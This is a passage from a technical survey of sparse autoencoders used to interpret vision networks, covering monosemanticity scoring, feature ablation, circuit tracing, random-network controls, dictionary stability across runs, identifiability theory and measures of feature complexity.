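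Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features: one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the mixed feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. This suggests that the mixed feature was an SAE error, but it also shows that the features depend on the penalty. Gorton presents these cases as examples, not as a systematic survey. The residual replacement study later found similar curve features in the second layer of a vision transformer, which together covered all angles.

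### Scoring whether a feature has one meaning

Human studies are expensive, so Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed an automatic *monosemanticity score*. It rests on the idea that if a feature has one meaning, the images that activate it should resemble each other. The calculation works as follows:

1. Use a separate image network, such as DINOv2, to turn each image into a vector, and compute the cosine similarity s of every pair of images.
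2. Rescale the feature's values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. Give each pair of images a weight r, the product of its two rescaled values.
4. Average the similarities using these weights:

MS = (sum of r × s over all pairs) / (sum of r over all pairs).

Suppose a feature has rescaled values of 1 and 0.8 for two photographs of koalas, 0.2 for a tree and 0 for a bus. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and each 0.1 to the tree. The three pairs that exclude the bus have weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16, and the other pairs have zero weight, so the score is 0.756 / 1.16 = 0.65.

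The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of by the sum of the weights. In this example, that would give a score of 0.13, and adding a hundred more images without koalas would reduce the score to 0.0001. The paper's text describes a weighted average, and its highest scores of 1.00 make sense only with the version above.

Pach and colleagues scored five layers of a large CLIP model. The best neuron in each layer scored 0.01. The best atom scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the SAE had as many atoms as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. The best score among tens of thousands of atoms is a generous measure, since an atom that fires on just two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1. Comparing whole dictionaries is more informative. In the last layer, about 90% of the atoms in the narrowest SAE scored higher than the neurons.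 Quadrupling the SAE's width raised scores overall, but widening it further eventually lowered them below those of the narrowest SAE.

The researchers also showed 71 people pairs of image sets and asked which set's images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56% when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. So the score is a good measure of how alike a feature's top images look to people.

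However, a feature can have one meaning even when the images that activate it look different. If Cammarata is right that InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, the neuron has one meaning but would get a low score because cats and cars look different. The score also favours narrow features. A dictionary that splits "dog" into breeds would probably score higher than one with a single dog atom, even if the network treats all dogs the same way.

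Chiaburu and colleagues compared the monosemanticity score with another automatic test. In that test, a captioning model describes each cell of a 4-by-4 grid laid over an image. A language model reads the captions and the feature's values for five images and guesses what the feature detects. It then uses this guess to predict the feature's values in ten other images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. A small survey supported this method. On 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with those of human participants at 0.62, with a wide confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

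Across 27 combinations of SAE, network and dataset, the two automatic scores did not correlate strongly. This may be only limited evidence about monosemanticity. All of the study's average monosemanticity scores were below 0.11, and the sparsest SAEs had the lowest. Dividing by the number of pairs would produce this pattern, because a feature that rarely fires gives most pairs a weight of zero. If the researchers used the printed formula, we can't infer from their result how the weighted average would have compared with the other score.

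### Changing a feature and observing the output

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature and run the rest of the network. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, do this in six steps:

1. Compute the code of an activation and the reconstruction.
2. Subtract the reconstruction from the activation to get the error.
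3. Change one coefficient, for example by setting it to zero.
4. Reconstruct the activation from the changed code.
5. Add the error from step 2.
6. Run the remaining layers on the result and compare the output with the original.

For example, suppose the atoms are (1, 0) for blue feathers and (0, 1) for a beak, and the SAE encodes the activation (2.1, 0.9) as (2, 1). The reconstruction is (2, 1) and the error is (0.1, −0.1). Setting blue feathers to zero gives (0, 1), and adding the error gives (0.1, 0.9). Because step 5 adds the error back, the activation moves only along the chosen atom, and the change in output doesn't include the effect of what the SAE failed to reconstruct. However, any part of the feature that the SAE missed stays in the activation.

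Stevens and colleagues applied this to a photograph of a blue jay. When they reduced a CLIP feature for blue feathers, the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In a beach scene, they suppressed a DINOv2 feature for sand in every patch. The labels of the sand patches changed to "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels of the other patches hardly changed.

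A person would predict both changes from the feature's top images, so they are better evidence than a drop in accuracy alone. But they are chosen examples, and the researchers don't report how often such edits work. The sand labels also come from a linear probe that the researchers trained on DINOv2's activations, so the experiment shows that the probe depends on the sand feature, but not necessarily that DINOv2 does.

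Pach and colleagues measured the effect over many features. They put an SAE into the image encoder of LLaVA, a language model that can process images, and set one feature at a time to 100 in every patch. They asked LLaVA to describe the image in one word. With random photographs as input, the similarity between that word and the feature's top images rose from 0.211 to 0.263. For comparison, ImageNet photographs have an average similarity of 0.283 to their correct class names and 0.185 to random class names. The edits therefore usually pushed the answer towards the feature's apparent meaning.

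Removing a feature gives stronger evidence that the network uses it than artificially adding it does. Adding a feature shows that later layers respond to its direction, but such large values may rarely occur in normal use. Removal tests whether the network depends on a feature that is already there, though it needs controls because almost any change to an activation can affect the output.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, describes suitable controls. Sharma trained an SAE on a ConvNeXt network that recognises 70 families of aircraft and chose eight features, such as fuselage windows and landing gear. One experiment compares setting a chosen feature to zero with setting a random feature to zero, and with passing the activation through the SAE unchanged. The random feature has to be active for the comparison to mean much, since setting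 an inactive feature to zero does nothing. Another experiment compares blurring the patch where the chosen feature is strongest with blurring a random patch. Sharma concludes that the features are relevant to the classes but that the evidence for a class is often spread over several features and places in the image. Some features also mix parts, such as one that responds mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s but sometimes to the area around their engines.

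### Tracing features through the layers

Editing one feature shows how it affects the output, but not how the network produced that output. The *residual replacement model* traces features through all the layers of a vision transformer. To build it, researchers trained an SAE on the running vector after each layer of DINOv2, CLIP and an ordinary vision transformer trained on labels. They also labelled 6,600 features by hand. Many features in the early layers respond to colours and lines, while those in later layers respond more often to objects and their parts. One feature in the middle of the network responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

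The method links features in neighbouring layers. The strength of the link from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is the product of three numbers:

- how much the class score changes when d increases slightly
- how much d changes when u increases slightly
- how far u is above its median value.

If these numbers are 0.5, 2 and 3, then u adds about 3 points to the class score through d. This only estimates the effect of a real edit, because it assumes the slopes stay the same over the whole change.

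To explain a prediction, the method selects the k most important features in the last layer, then the k features in the previous layer with the strongest links to those, and so on back to the first layer. The result is called a *circuit*. To keep the circuit small enough to read, the method averages each feature over all patches and doesn't model which patch attends to which. A circuit can therefore show that a fur feature contributes to a dog feature, but not where in the image the fur was.

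*Faithfulness* measures how much of the class score the circuit preserves when every feature outside it is set to its median. If the full network gives a score of 10, an empty circuit gives 2 and the chosen circuit gives 9, faithfulness is (9 − 2) / (10 − 2), or about 88%. The researchers tested circuits of many sizes on 1,500 ImageNet images and averaged the results across sizes.

| Circuit made of | Vision transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
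|---|---|---|---|
| random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Selected features preserve much more of the score than the same number of selected neurons. Part of the gain comes from correcting for noisy gradients, which make estimates of how one quantity affects another unreliable in vision transformers. Without the correction, faithfulness for features was 74.2%, 64.1% and 52.2%.

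A set of features could have high faithfulness, meaning that it preserves the output, even if the method had misjudged how the features affect each other. To test these links, the researchers removed a circuit's features in one layer and measured how much the activations of its features in later layers fell. The average fall was about 54% in all three networks, compared with 31–36% for random circuits. The links are clearly better than chance, but by less than the faithfulness scores might suggest, because removing random features also has a considerable effect.

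### Would random features pass the same tests?

A test of interpretability is only useful if meaningless features fail it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this by training SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, after replacing those weights with random numbers. For each feature, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether words marked in a text activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

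The descriptions may still be right even though a random network has learned nothing. Such a network passes on much of the structure of its input, so an SAE can find a real and easily described feature that responds to a single word. When Heap and colleagues instead kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

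The random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while the trained networks' features responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The scores didn't capture this difference in "abstractness", which Heap and colleagues suggest measuring as well. They also point to earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones.

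None of this involved vision, but the same problem could easily arise there, since Olshausen and Field found edge-like atoms in raw photographs without using a network. An SAE trained on a random vision network might therefore find interpretable features for edges and colours, though it seems less likely to find one for the foreheads of different animals. The progression from colours to objects in the residual replacement study is thus some evidence of learned features, but a proper test would compare the results with those from a random network of the same design.

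Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a different control, keeping the trained network but making part of the SAE random. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions: one with fixed random atoms, one with fixed random encoder weights, and one whose atoms could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The third version nearly matched an ordinary SAE on automatic interpretability (0.88 compared with 0.90) and did at least as well at editing facts in the model's output.

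The third version is only partly random, because training could move its atoms as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. That still allows an atom to have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start, whereas two random directions in a space this large have a similarity close to 0. Training could therefore move the atoms a long way towards useful directions. The versions with fixed parts did worse, explaining about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and scoring around 0.6 on editing, compared with 0.72–0.74. Even so, a score of 0.6 with random atoms shows that a successful edit does not prove that an atom is one of the network's own features, because an atom that merely overlaps with the right direction can also change the output.

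Korznikov and colleagues also ran this kind of control on a vision network, CLIP, but they randomised the SAE and not CLIP itself. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied a similar control to the monosemanticity score, using vectors that represent places on Earth and satellite images of those places. The study measured how far each SAE scored above a baseline feature that fires equally everywhere. SAEs with fixed random atoms achieved 83–87% of the trained SAEs' margin over this baseline, while individual neurons had no margin. Most of the improvement over neurons therefore came from the sparse code, and only a small part from learning the atoms. The same may be true of the large gap that Pach and colleagues found in CLIP, which they measured against neurons and not a random dictionary.

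## Do repeated runs find the same features?

Training an SAE starts from random weights and uses the activations in a random order, so two runs can produce different dictionaries. A feature that belongs to the network should appear in both, so a feature found in only one may be an accident of that run. *Stability* measures how closely the two dictionaries match.

### Pairing the atoms of two dictionaries

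The order of the atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary, so atom 12 in one run may correspond to atom 1,851 in another. Researchers therefore pair up the atoms before comparing them. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, without having to try every possibility. Stability is the average similarity under that pairing:

stability = (sum of the cosine similarities of the paired atoms) / (number of pairs)

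Suppose one run finds an atom for ears, (1, 0), and an atom for whiskers, (0, 1). A second run finds P = (0.28, 0.96) and Q = (0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarities are:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| ears | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| whiskers | 0.96 | 0.60 |

Pairing ears with P and whiskers with Q gives an average of 0.44. Pairing ears with Q and whiskers with P gives 0.88, so the stability is 0.88.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same DINOv2 activations, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. These are the stabilities of the 2,000-atom dictionaries whose reconstruction errors appeared earlier:

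| Method | Stability |
|---|---|
| Convex-NMF | 0.933 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 |
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 |

TopK and JumpReLU, which had the lowest reconstruction error, were the least stable. The pattern was similar when 5% or 10% of the data changed between runs.

The two NMF variants may score high partly because the atoms within each dictionary resemble each other. Their dictionaries have stable ranks of 5 to 7, compared with 142 for TopK, so much of their variation lies along a few directions. Each also contains at least two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.999. When atoms are this similar, an atom from one run can easily have a close match in the other, even if the two dictionaries differ in the details.

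### Why 0.5 does not mean that half the features are shared

Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that a stability of 0.5 means half the features survive and the other half are new and orthogonal to the old ones. But very different sets of similarities have the same average:

| Similarities of four pairs | Average | Pairs above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.95, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.5 | 1 |
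| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The top row fits their interpretation but is unlikely, because even unrelated atoms usually have partners with some similarity. In a space of 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 2,000 others has a similarity of about 0.12. Intermediate values also occur, where two atoms are neither the same feature nor unrelated. In one TopK run on DINOv2, the second most important feature for rabbits had a similarity of 0.58 to its best match in another run.

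To estimate how many features two runs share, researchers have to compare individual pairs of features and choose a similarity threshold. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired features once by their atoms and once by their encoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 atoms, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 atoms, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

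In Pythia, the similarities between features from different runs fell into a high group and a low group, so most features either had a clear counterpart or had none. This fits a dictionary that is half shared between runs better than one in which every atom moves a little. The average similarity would still overstate the share of features with a counterpart, because the low group's similarities are above zero.

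Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A written explanation of it scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fires, but its partner in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10.

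### Which features reappear

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they calculated the share of other runs that contained an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The share averaged about 75%. Many features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

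The unstable features fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing them also had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and the model's predictions, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for the difference in frequency. A study of only the most important features will therefore probably find less instability than one that averages over the whole dictionary.

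Instability may also arise because runs divide the same space differently. In the earlier example of curve orientations on a circle, a TopK SAE with four atoms and one active at a time could place them at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° in one run, and at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° in another, with the same error. Each atom's best match in the other run would then be only 0.71, although both dictionaries cover the same circle. Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2. Individual unstable atoms rarely reappeared, but the subspace they span was similar from run to run. That subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, so finding it again is much weaker evidence than finding an individual feature again.

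Longer training helps separate runs find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller amounts, so a researcher who stops training when the error levels off may stop long before the features settle. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss.

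Results conflict on which type of SAE is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than ReLU with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Position*, in the settings they chose. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) suggests that differences in the number of dead atoms may explain part of the disagreement. This is plausible, because a dead atom stops learning from the data and would match an atom in another run only by chance.

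The DINOv2 table shows the same order that Paulo and Belrose found, but TopK's score varies between studies. It is 0.542 in the table, while Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) got 0.836 for TopK on DINOv2 in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 4,096 atoms with 40 active at a time, whereas the dictionary in the table had 2,000 atoms with about 200 active. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the number of active atoms rises, which may explain some of the gap. The training procedures also differed.

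### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues proposed making SAEs more stable by constructing the atoms from the data. In an ordinary SAE, an atom can point anywhere, including in directions in which no activation lies. In an *archetypal SAE*, as in Convex-NMF, every atom must be a convex mixture of activations, so it lies in their *convex hull*, the set of all such mixtures.

Computing weights over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so the method first summarises them:

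1. K-means groups the activations into 32,000 clusters. The cluster centres become the rows of a table C, which stays fixed.
2. A table W holds one row of weights per atom. The dictionary is D = WC.
3. Training adjusts W and the encoder to reduce the reconstruction error. After each step, the method sets negative weights to zero and rescales each row to add up to 1.

Suppose the centres are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give the atom (0.75, 0.5). No allowed weights give (−1, 0), because that point lies outside the triangle formed by the centres.

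The centres are averages themselves, so they miss the most extreme activations. The *relaxed archetypal SAE* therefore lets each atom move a short distance away from its weighted average:

D = WC + Λ, where each row of Λ has a length of at most δ.

On DINOv2, the relaxed version had a stability of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE, and their R² was almost the same. If the comparison is fair, the constraint removes most of the instability without making reconstruction much worse.

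Fel and colleagues also reported two benefits that don't involve repeated runs. One is that the relaxed version's atoms can align more closely with the directions that a classifier uses. To measure this, they found the atom that best aligns with each class's weights in the network's final layer, then averaged these alignments across classes. With 32,000 atoms, the relaxed version scored 0.62 on ResNet50 and 0.56 on ConvNeXt, while TopK scored 0.31 and 0.17. With 512 atoms on ConvNeXt, however, the relaxed version scored 0.12, while TopK scored 0.17.

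The other test uses collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. The dictionary has one atom per object in the set, and the test checks whether each object's presence can be predicted from a single atom's coefficient. The relaxed version was right 94–96% of the time and TopK 81–83%. TopK's result is weaker than it looks, because each object is missing from most collages, and always answering "absent" would be right 56–80% of the time.

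### The shared starting point

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the gain in stability comes from how the runs start. An archetypal SAE's initial weights set each atom to one k-means cluster centre. K-means gives the same centres every time if the data and its own seed stay the same, so all the archetypal runs began with identical dictionaries, while the ordinary SAEs began with different random ones.

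Agreement between runs at the end of training is hard to interpret by itself. Running the same program twice with the same seed gives a stability of 1, but this is not evidence about the network. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from *stabilisation*, in which runs that start far apart move closer together. Only stabilisation shows that the data lead different runs towards the same features.

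They tested the explanation on DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits, using the public notebook that accompanies the archetypal SAE paper. They define distance as one minus stability, so lower is better.

| SAE | Distance between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

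An ordinary SAE given the same starting point as the archetypal SAE was more stable and had better reconstruction. The gain in stability doesn't require the archetypal constraint, which made both measures worse in this experiment. The stability ranking was the same on Pythia 160M, where the distances were 0.200 for the ordinary SAE, 0.170 for the archetypal SAE and 0.112 for the ordinary SAE with the shared starting point.

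Brzozowski and Chung also tested archetypal runs that start apart, which the table doesn't cover. They used Pythia and measured the distance from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run. Archetypal runs with random weights began about 0.88 apart and were still 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK runs ended 0.17 apart. Both kinds of run stabilised, but the ordinary ones did so faster.

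This is a strong objection to the original comparison, but the evidence about vision is narrow. It covers one image class, rabbits, and one group of settings, with 20 passes over the data. The experiment with separate starting points used only a language model. The constraint seems useless on rabbits but might help on ImageNet, which is much more varied. A better test would compute new cluster centres for each run, using different images and a different seed, and compare the distances before and after training. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

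Brzozowski and Chung make no claim about whether archetypal SAEs have the other two benefits, being better at finding a classifier's directions and at separating objects in a collage. They also accept that atoms built from real activations may be easier to visualise.

### How uncentred activations inflate similarity

Cosine similarity compares directions measured from the origin. If all the activations lie far from the origin on the same side, they have similar directions even when the differences between them are large. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1.

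*Centring* means subtracting the mean activation before training. Brzozowski and Chung found that it reduced the average similarity between different cluster centres in DINOv2 from 0.298 to −0.001. If the data isn't centred, any method that keeps its atoms near such centres will get some similarity from the shared mean alone.

The archetypal SAE paper says that the researchers standardised each coordinate, which would have removed the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library, so the published stabilities may include this bias. The bias can't explain them entirely, since it raises the score for unrelated atoms by only about 0.3, far below 0.927. It doesn't affect the comparison in the rabbit table, because Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations there.

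### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

Repeated runs can be expected to agree only if one dictionary fits the data better than all others. Mathematicians call such a dictionary *identifiable*. Whether the codes are unique is a separate question, because they may be ambiguous even when the runs agree on the atoms.

For a fixed dictionary, the codes are unique if no small group of atoms can cancel out. Suppose two codes with at most k active atoms each build the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives a code with at most 2k non-zero coefficients that builds zero. If the dictionary allows no such code except zero itself, the two original codes must be the same. The *restricted isometry property* is a stronger version of this requirement, which also protects against small errors. It says that every code z with at most 2k non-zero coefficients builds an activation of about its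 own length:

(1 − γ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖zD‖² ≤ (1 + γ)‖z‖², with γ well below 1.

The earlier dictionary with atoms for ears, whiskers and a cat's face fails this test when k = 2. The codes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) produce the same activation, so their difference, (1.2, 1.6, −2), produces zero. The dictionary passes the test when k = 1, because the requirement covers only pairs of atoms and no pair cancels out. In that case, (0, 0, 2) is the only code with one nonzero entry that produces this activation.

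When the dictionary is also unknown, the features can be recovered only if they appear in enough different combinations. If ears and whiskers always occurred together in the same proportion, no method could separate them. Dorrell shows which features are optimal solutions of dictionary learning with an L1 penalty. A set of features is optimal if switching one off leaves the others free to take their whole range of values. Two features that are never off at the same time can be unstable if their directions are similar, because a single merged atom can represent much of what they have in common.

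Even when one dictionary is best, training may not find it. The loss has many local minima, and different seeds can lead to different ones. Dorrell proves that an equivalent form of the problem has no bad local minima if the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 atoms for N activations. For the 250 million activations in the DINOv2 experiment, this threshold is about 30 quadrillion atoms.

### Identifiable SAEs

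Nelson and colleagues tried to adapt these conditions to SAEs of a practical size. Checking the restricted isometry property for every possible group of atoms is infeasible, so they require it only for the groups that occur in the data. They prove that two SAEs will then have nearly the same atoms and codes if both reconstruct almost every activation accurately and the features occur in varied combinations and strengths. The difference between the two SAEs goes to zero as the reconstruction error does, but real SAEs leave a substantial error, so the theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for them.

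They also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different atoms for the same input. This matters whenever "feature" refers to a coefficient and not just a direction, because two runs could learn the same grass atom but activate it on different images.

Their *identifiable SAE* changes a TopK SAE in up to three ways:

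- It keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so one atom can represent both ends of an axis.
- It adds a penalty when atoms that are likely to be active together overlap.
- In one version, the encoder refines its code over five steps instead of computing it in one.

To compare codes, the researchers pair the atoms of two runs and divide the number of atoms active in both by the number active in either. If each run activates 40 atoms and 27 of them match, the overlap is 27 / 53, or 0.51. The results on DINOv2 were:

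| SAE | Error | Similarity of atoms | Overlap of active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| with negative coefficients | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| with the penalty as well | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| with the five-step encoder as well | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On artificial data with independent random atoms, all three changes together raised the overlap from 0.113 to 0.997. On DINOv2, no version improved both the error and the stability. The penalty made the codes somewhat more consistent but raised the error, while the five-step encoder lowered the error but made the codes less consistent. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle for the five-step version. Its encoder can represent the right codes, as the artificial data show, but training on real activations doesn't lead different runs to the same codes.

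Atom similarity alone can overstate how much two runs agree. In the table, it is 0.836 for TopK, but two runs typically agree on only about 27 of the 40 active atoms.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K atoms from one true dictionary, and that this dictionary satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property for codes with up to 2K active atoms. They also assume that the features occur in all combinations with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that any other well-behaved dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly can't use fewer than K active atoms per input. If it has fewer atoms in total than the true dictionary, it must use at least 2K of them for some inputs.

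Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for both. To describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word meaning "without the pavement". Once trees and pavements appear apart, separate words are more efficient, because a tree on its own takes one word instead of two.

The theorem assumes that true atoms exist, so it can't show that they do. Peng and colleagues therefore derived consequences that they could test. Their *recovery principle* says that a dictionary that is too small for all the atoms will still find the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries will add rarer ones, provided that the number of active atoms is suitable. This leads to three predictions, which they tested on two models that turn texts into vectors:

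- Features in a small SAE should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 atoms had a match, with a similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE up to 131,072 atoms.
- SAEs trained on different data should share features that are common in both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA.
- Large SAEs should find general features as well as the specific ones below them. On hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, detection at every level was best in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms.

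The persistence across sizes is surprising if larger dictionaries split every direction into narrower ones. But the results fit the theory only loosely. About 30% of the small dictionary's directions disappeared as dictionary size increased, and the theory doesn't predict a specific percentage to test this against. Common directions might also persist for other reasons, such as strong clusters in the data. Nobody has yet run these tests on a vision network.

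Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of general and specific features in a single SAE, including "music" and "jazz", which seems to contradict Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary has no nested features. The difference probably comes from how the two studies treat sparsity. Merging "music" and "jazz" into one atom always lowers Dorrell's L1 penalty. TopK doesn't penalize an SAE for using up to k atoms at once, so the SAE can keep both features if k is large enough. Consistent with this, the general feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to detect and then easier again as the SAEs grew, but this dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active atoms as the largest.

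### Features shared by different networks

If features reflect the visual world and not just one network's training, different networks should share some of them. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such features in the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on class labels. Comparing three separate dictionaries would have been awkward, because the same direction means different things in different networks. They instead trained one model with a single code for all three networks. Each training step works as follows:

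1. Pick one of the networks at random and use its own encoder to turn its activations into codes.
2. Use each network's own dictionary to reconstruct that network's activations from those codes.
3. Add up the three reconstruction errors and adjust the chosen encoder and its dictionary to reduce the total.

A code computed from DINOv2 has to reconstruct SigLIP's activations for the same images. It explained some of the variance in the other networks' activations, but less than in DINOv2's.

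The researchers measured how evenly each of the 6,144 features fires across the three networks to find out which features are shared. A feature scores 1 if it fires equally often in all three networks, 0.63 if it fires equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, a second group scored around 0.6, and few scored below 0.2.

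A feature can fire equally often in all three networks but on different things, so the researchers also counted how often it fires in all three at the same place in an image. For about the 100 most important features, this happened 50–80% of the times the feature fired. Averages over more features were lower, at 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the vision transformer and 34% for SigLIP. The most consistently shared features therefore seem to be a small group, which includes colours, dog faces and bolts.

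Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also the most universal, since the number of joint firings correlates with importance at 0.63. They define importance by a feature's average coefficient. Features that fire often tend to have higher average coefficients and also have more chances to fire together, so part of the correlation comes from the measures themselves. The percentages of joint firing avoid this problem, and they are still higher for the most important features than for less important ones.

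The researchers also compared the shared dictionary with ordinary SAEs trained on each network separately. With a lenient threshold of 0.5, they found matches for 38% of the features in the vision transformer, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP. They take the unmatched features as evidence that joint training finds features that separate training misses. But two ordinary SAEs trained on the same network also differ considerably, so some of these mismatches would probably occur without joint training. Training a second ordinary SAE on each network and comparing it with the first would show how many.

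Some features fired only in DINOv2, in response to lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, and the top faces of box-shaped objects. These features resemble the depth cues that other researchers found in DINOv2 with a separate dictionary. They are unlikely to be products of the joint training, because it rewards features that help reconstruct all three networks.

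## How can the complexity of a feature be measured?

Two features can be equally stable and easy to name, yet take very different amounts of computation to produce. A feature for blue sky may be little more than a weighted sum of pixel colours, while a feature for whiskers has to respond to thin lines of many colours and angles, but only beside an animal's nose. Researchers have proposed several ways to score the complexity of features or layers, but they don't all define complexity the same way.

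### Why Shannon information does not measure difficulty

*Mutual information*, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It can't distinguish features that are easy to compute from hard ones, because a network computes every feature from the pixels, so the pixels always determine its value. For example, if half of all photographs show whiskers, an observer who hasn't yet looked at a photograph has one bit of uncertainty about whether it shows them, as with a coin toss. Seeing the photograph removes the whole bit, and the same is true for sky if half of all photographs show sky.

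Reversible transformations don't change mutual information. In their complexity study of ResNet50, Fel and colleagues give the examples of encrypting an image and shuffling its pixels. Anyone with the key can recover the original, so the encrypted file contains as much Shannon information about whiskers as the photograph, but a classifier without the key couldn't use that information.

The shuffling example also shows that difficulty depends on the observer. Suppose a program shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way. A linear probe trained on the shuffled pixels does just as well as before, because training can rearrange its weights to match. A convolutional network does worse, because its small filters rely on neighbouring pixels being related.

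In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. They make the same objection to *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity. But an observer with limited time and no access to the generator's starting value can't distinguish the output from noise.

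### V-information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) solve this by specifying what the observer can compute. They start with a *predictive family* V, the set of predictors the observer may use. Each predictor f receives either an input x or nothing (∅), and outputs a probability distribution over the possible values of z. Its loss is −log of the probability it gave the true value, so a higher probability means a lower loss.

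The *V-entropy* of z is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve without the input:

H_V(z) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[∅](z)

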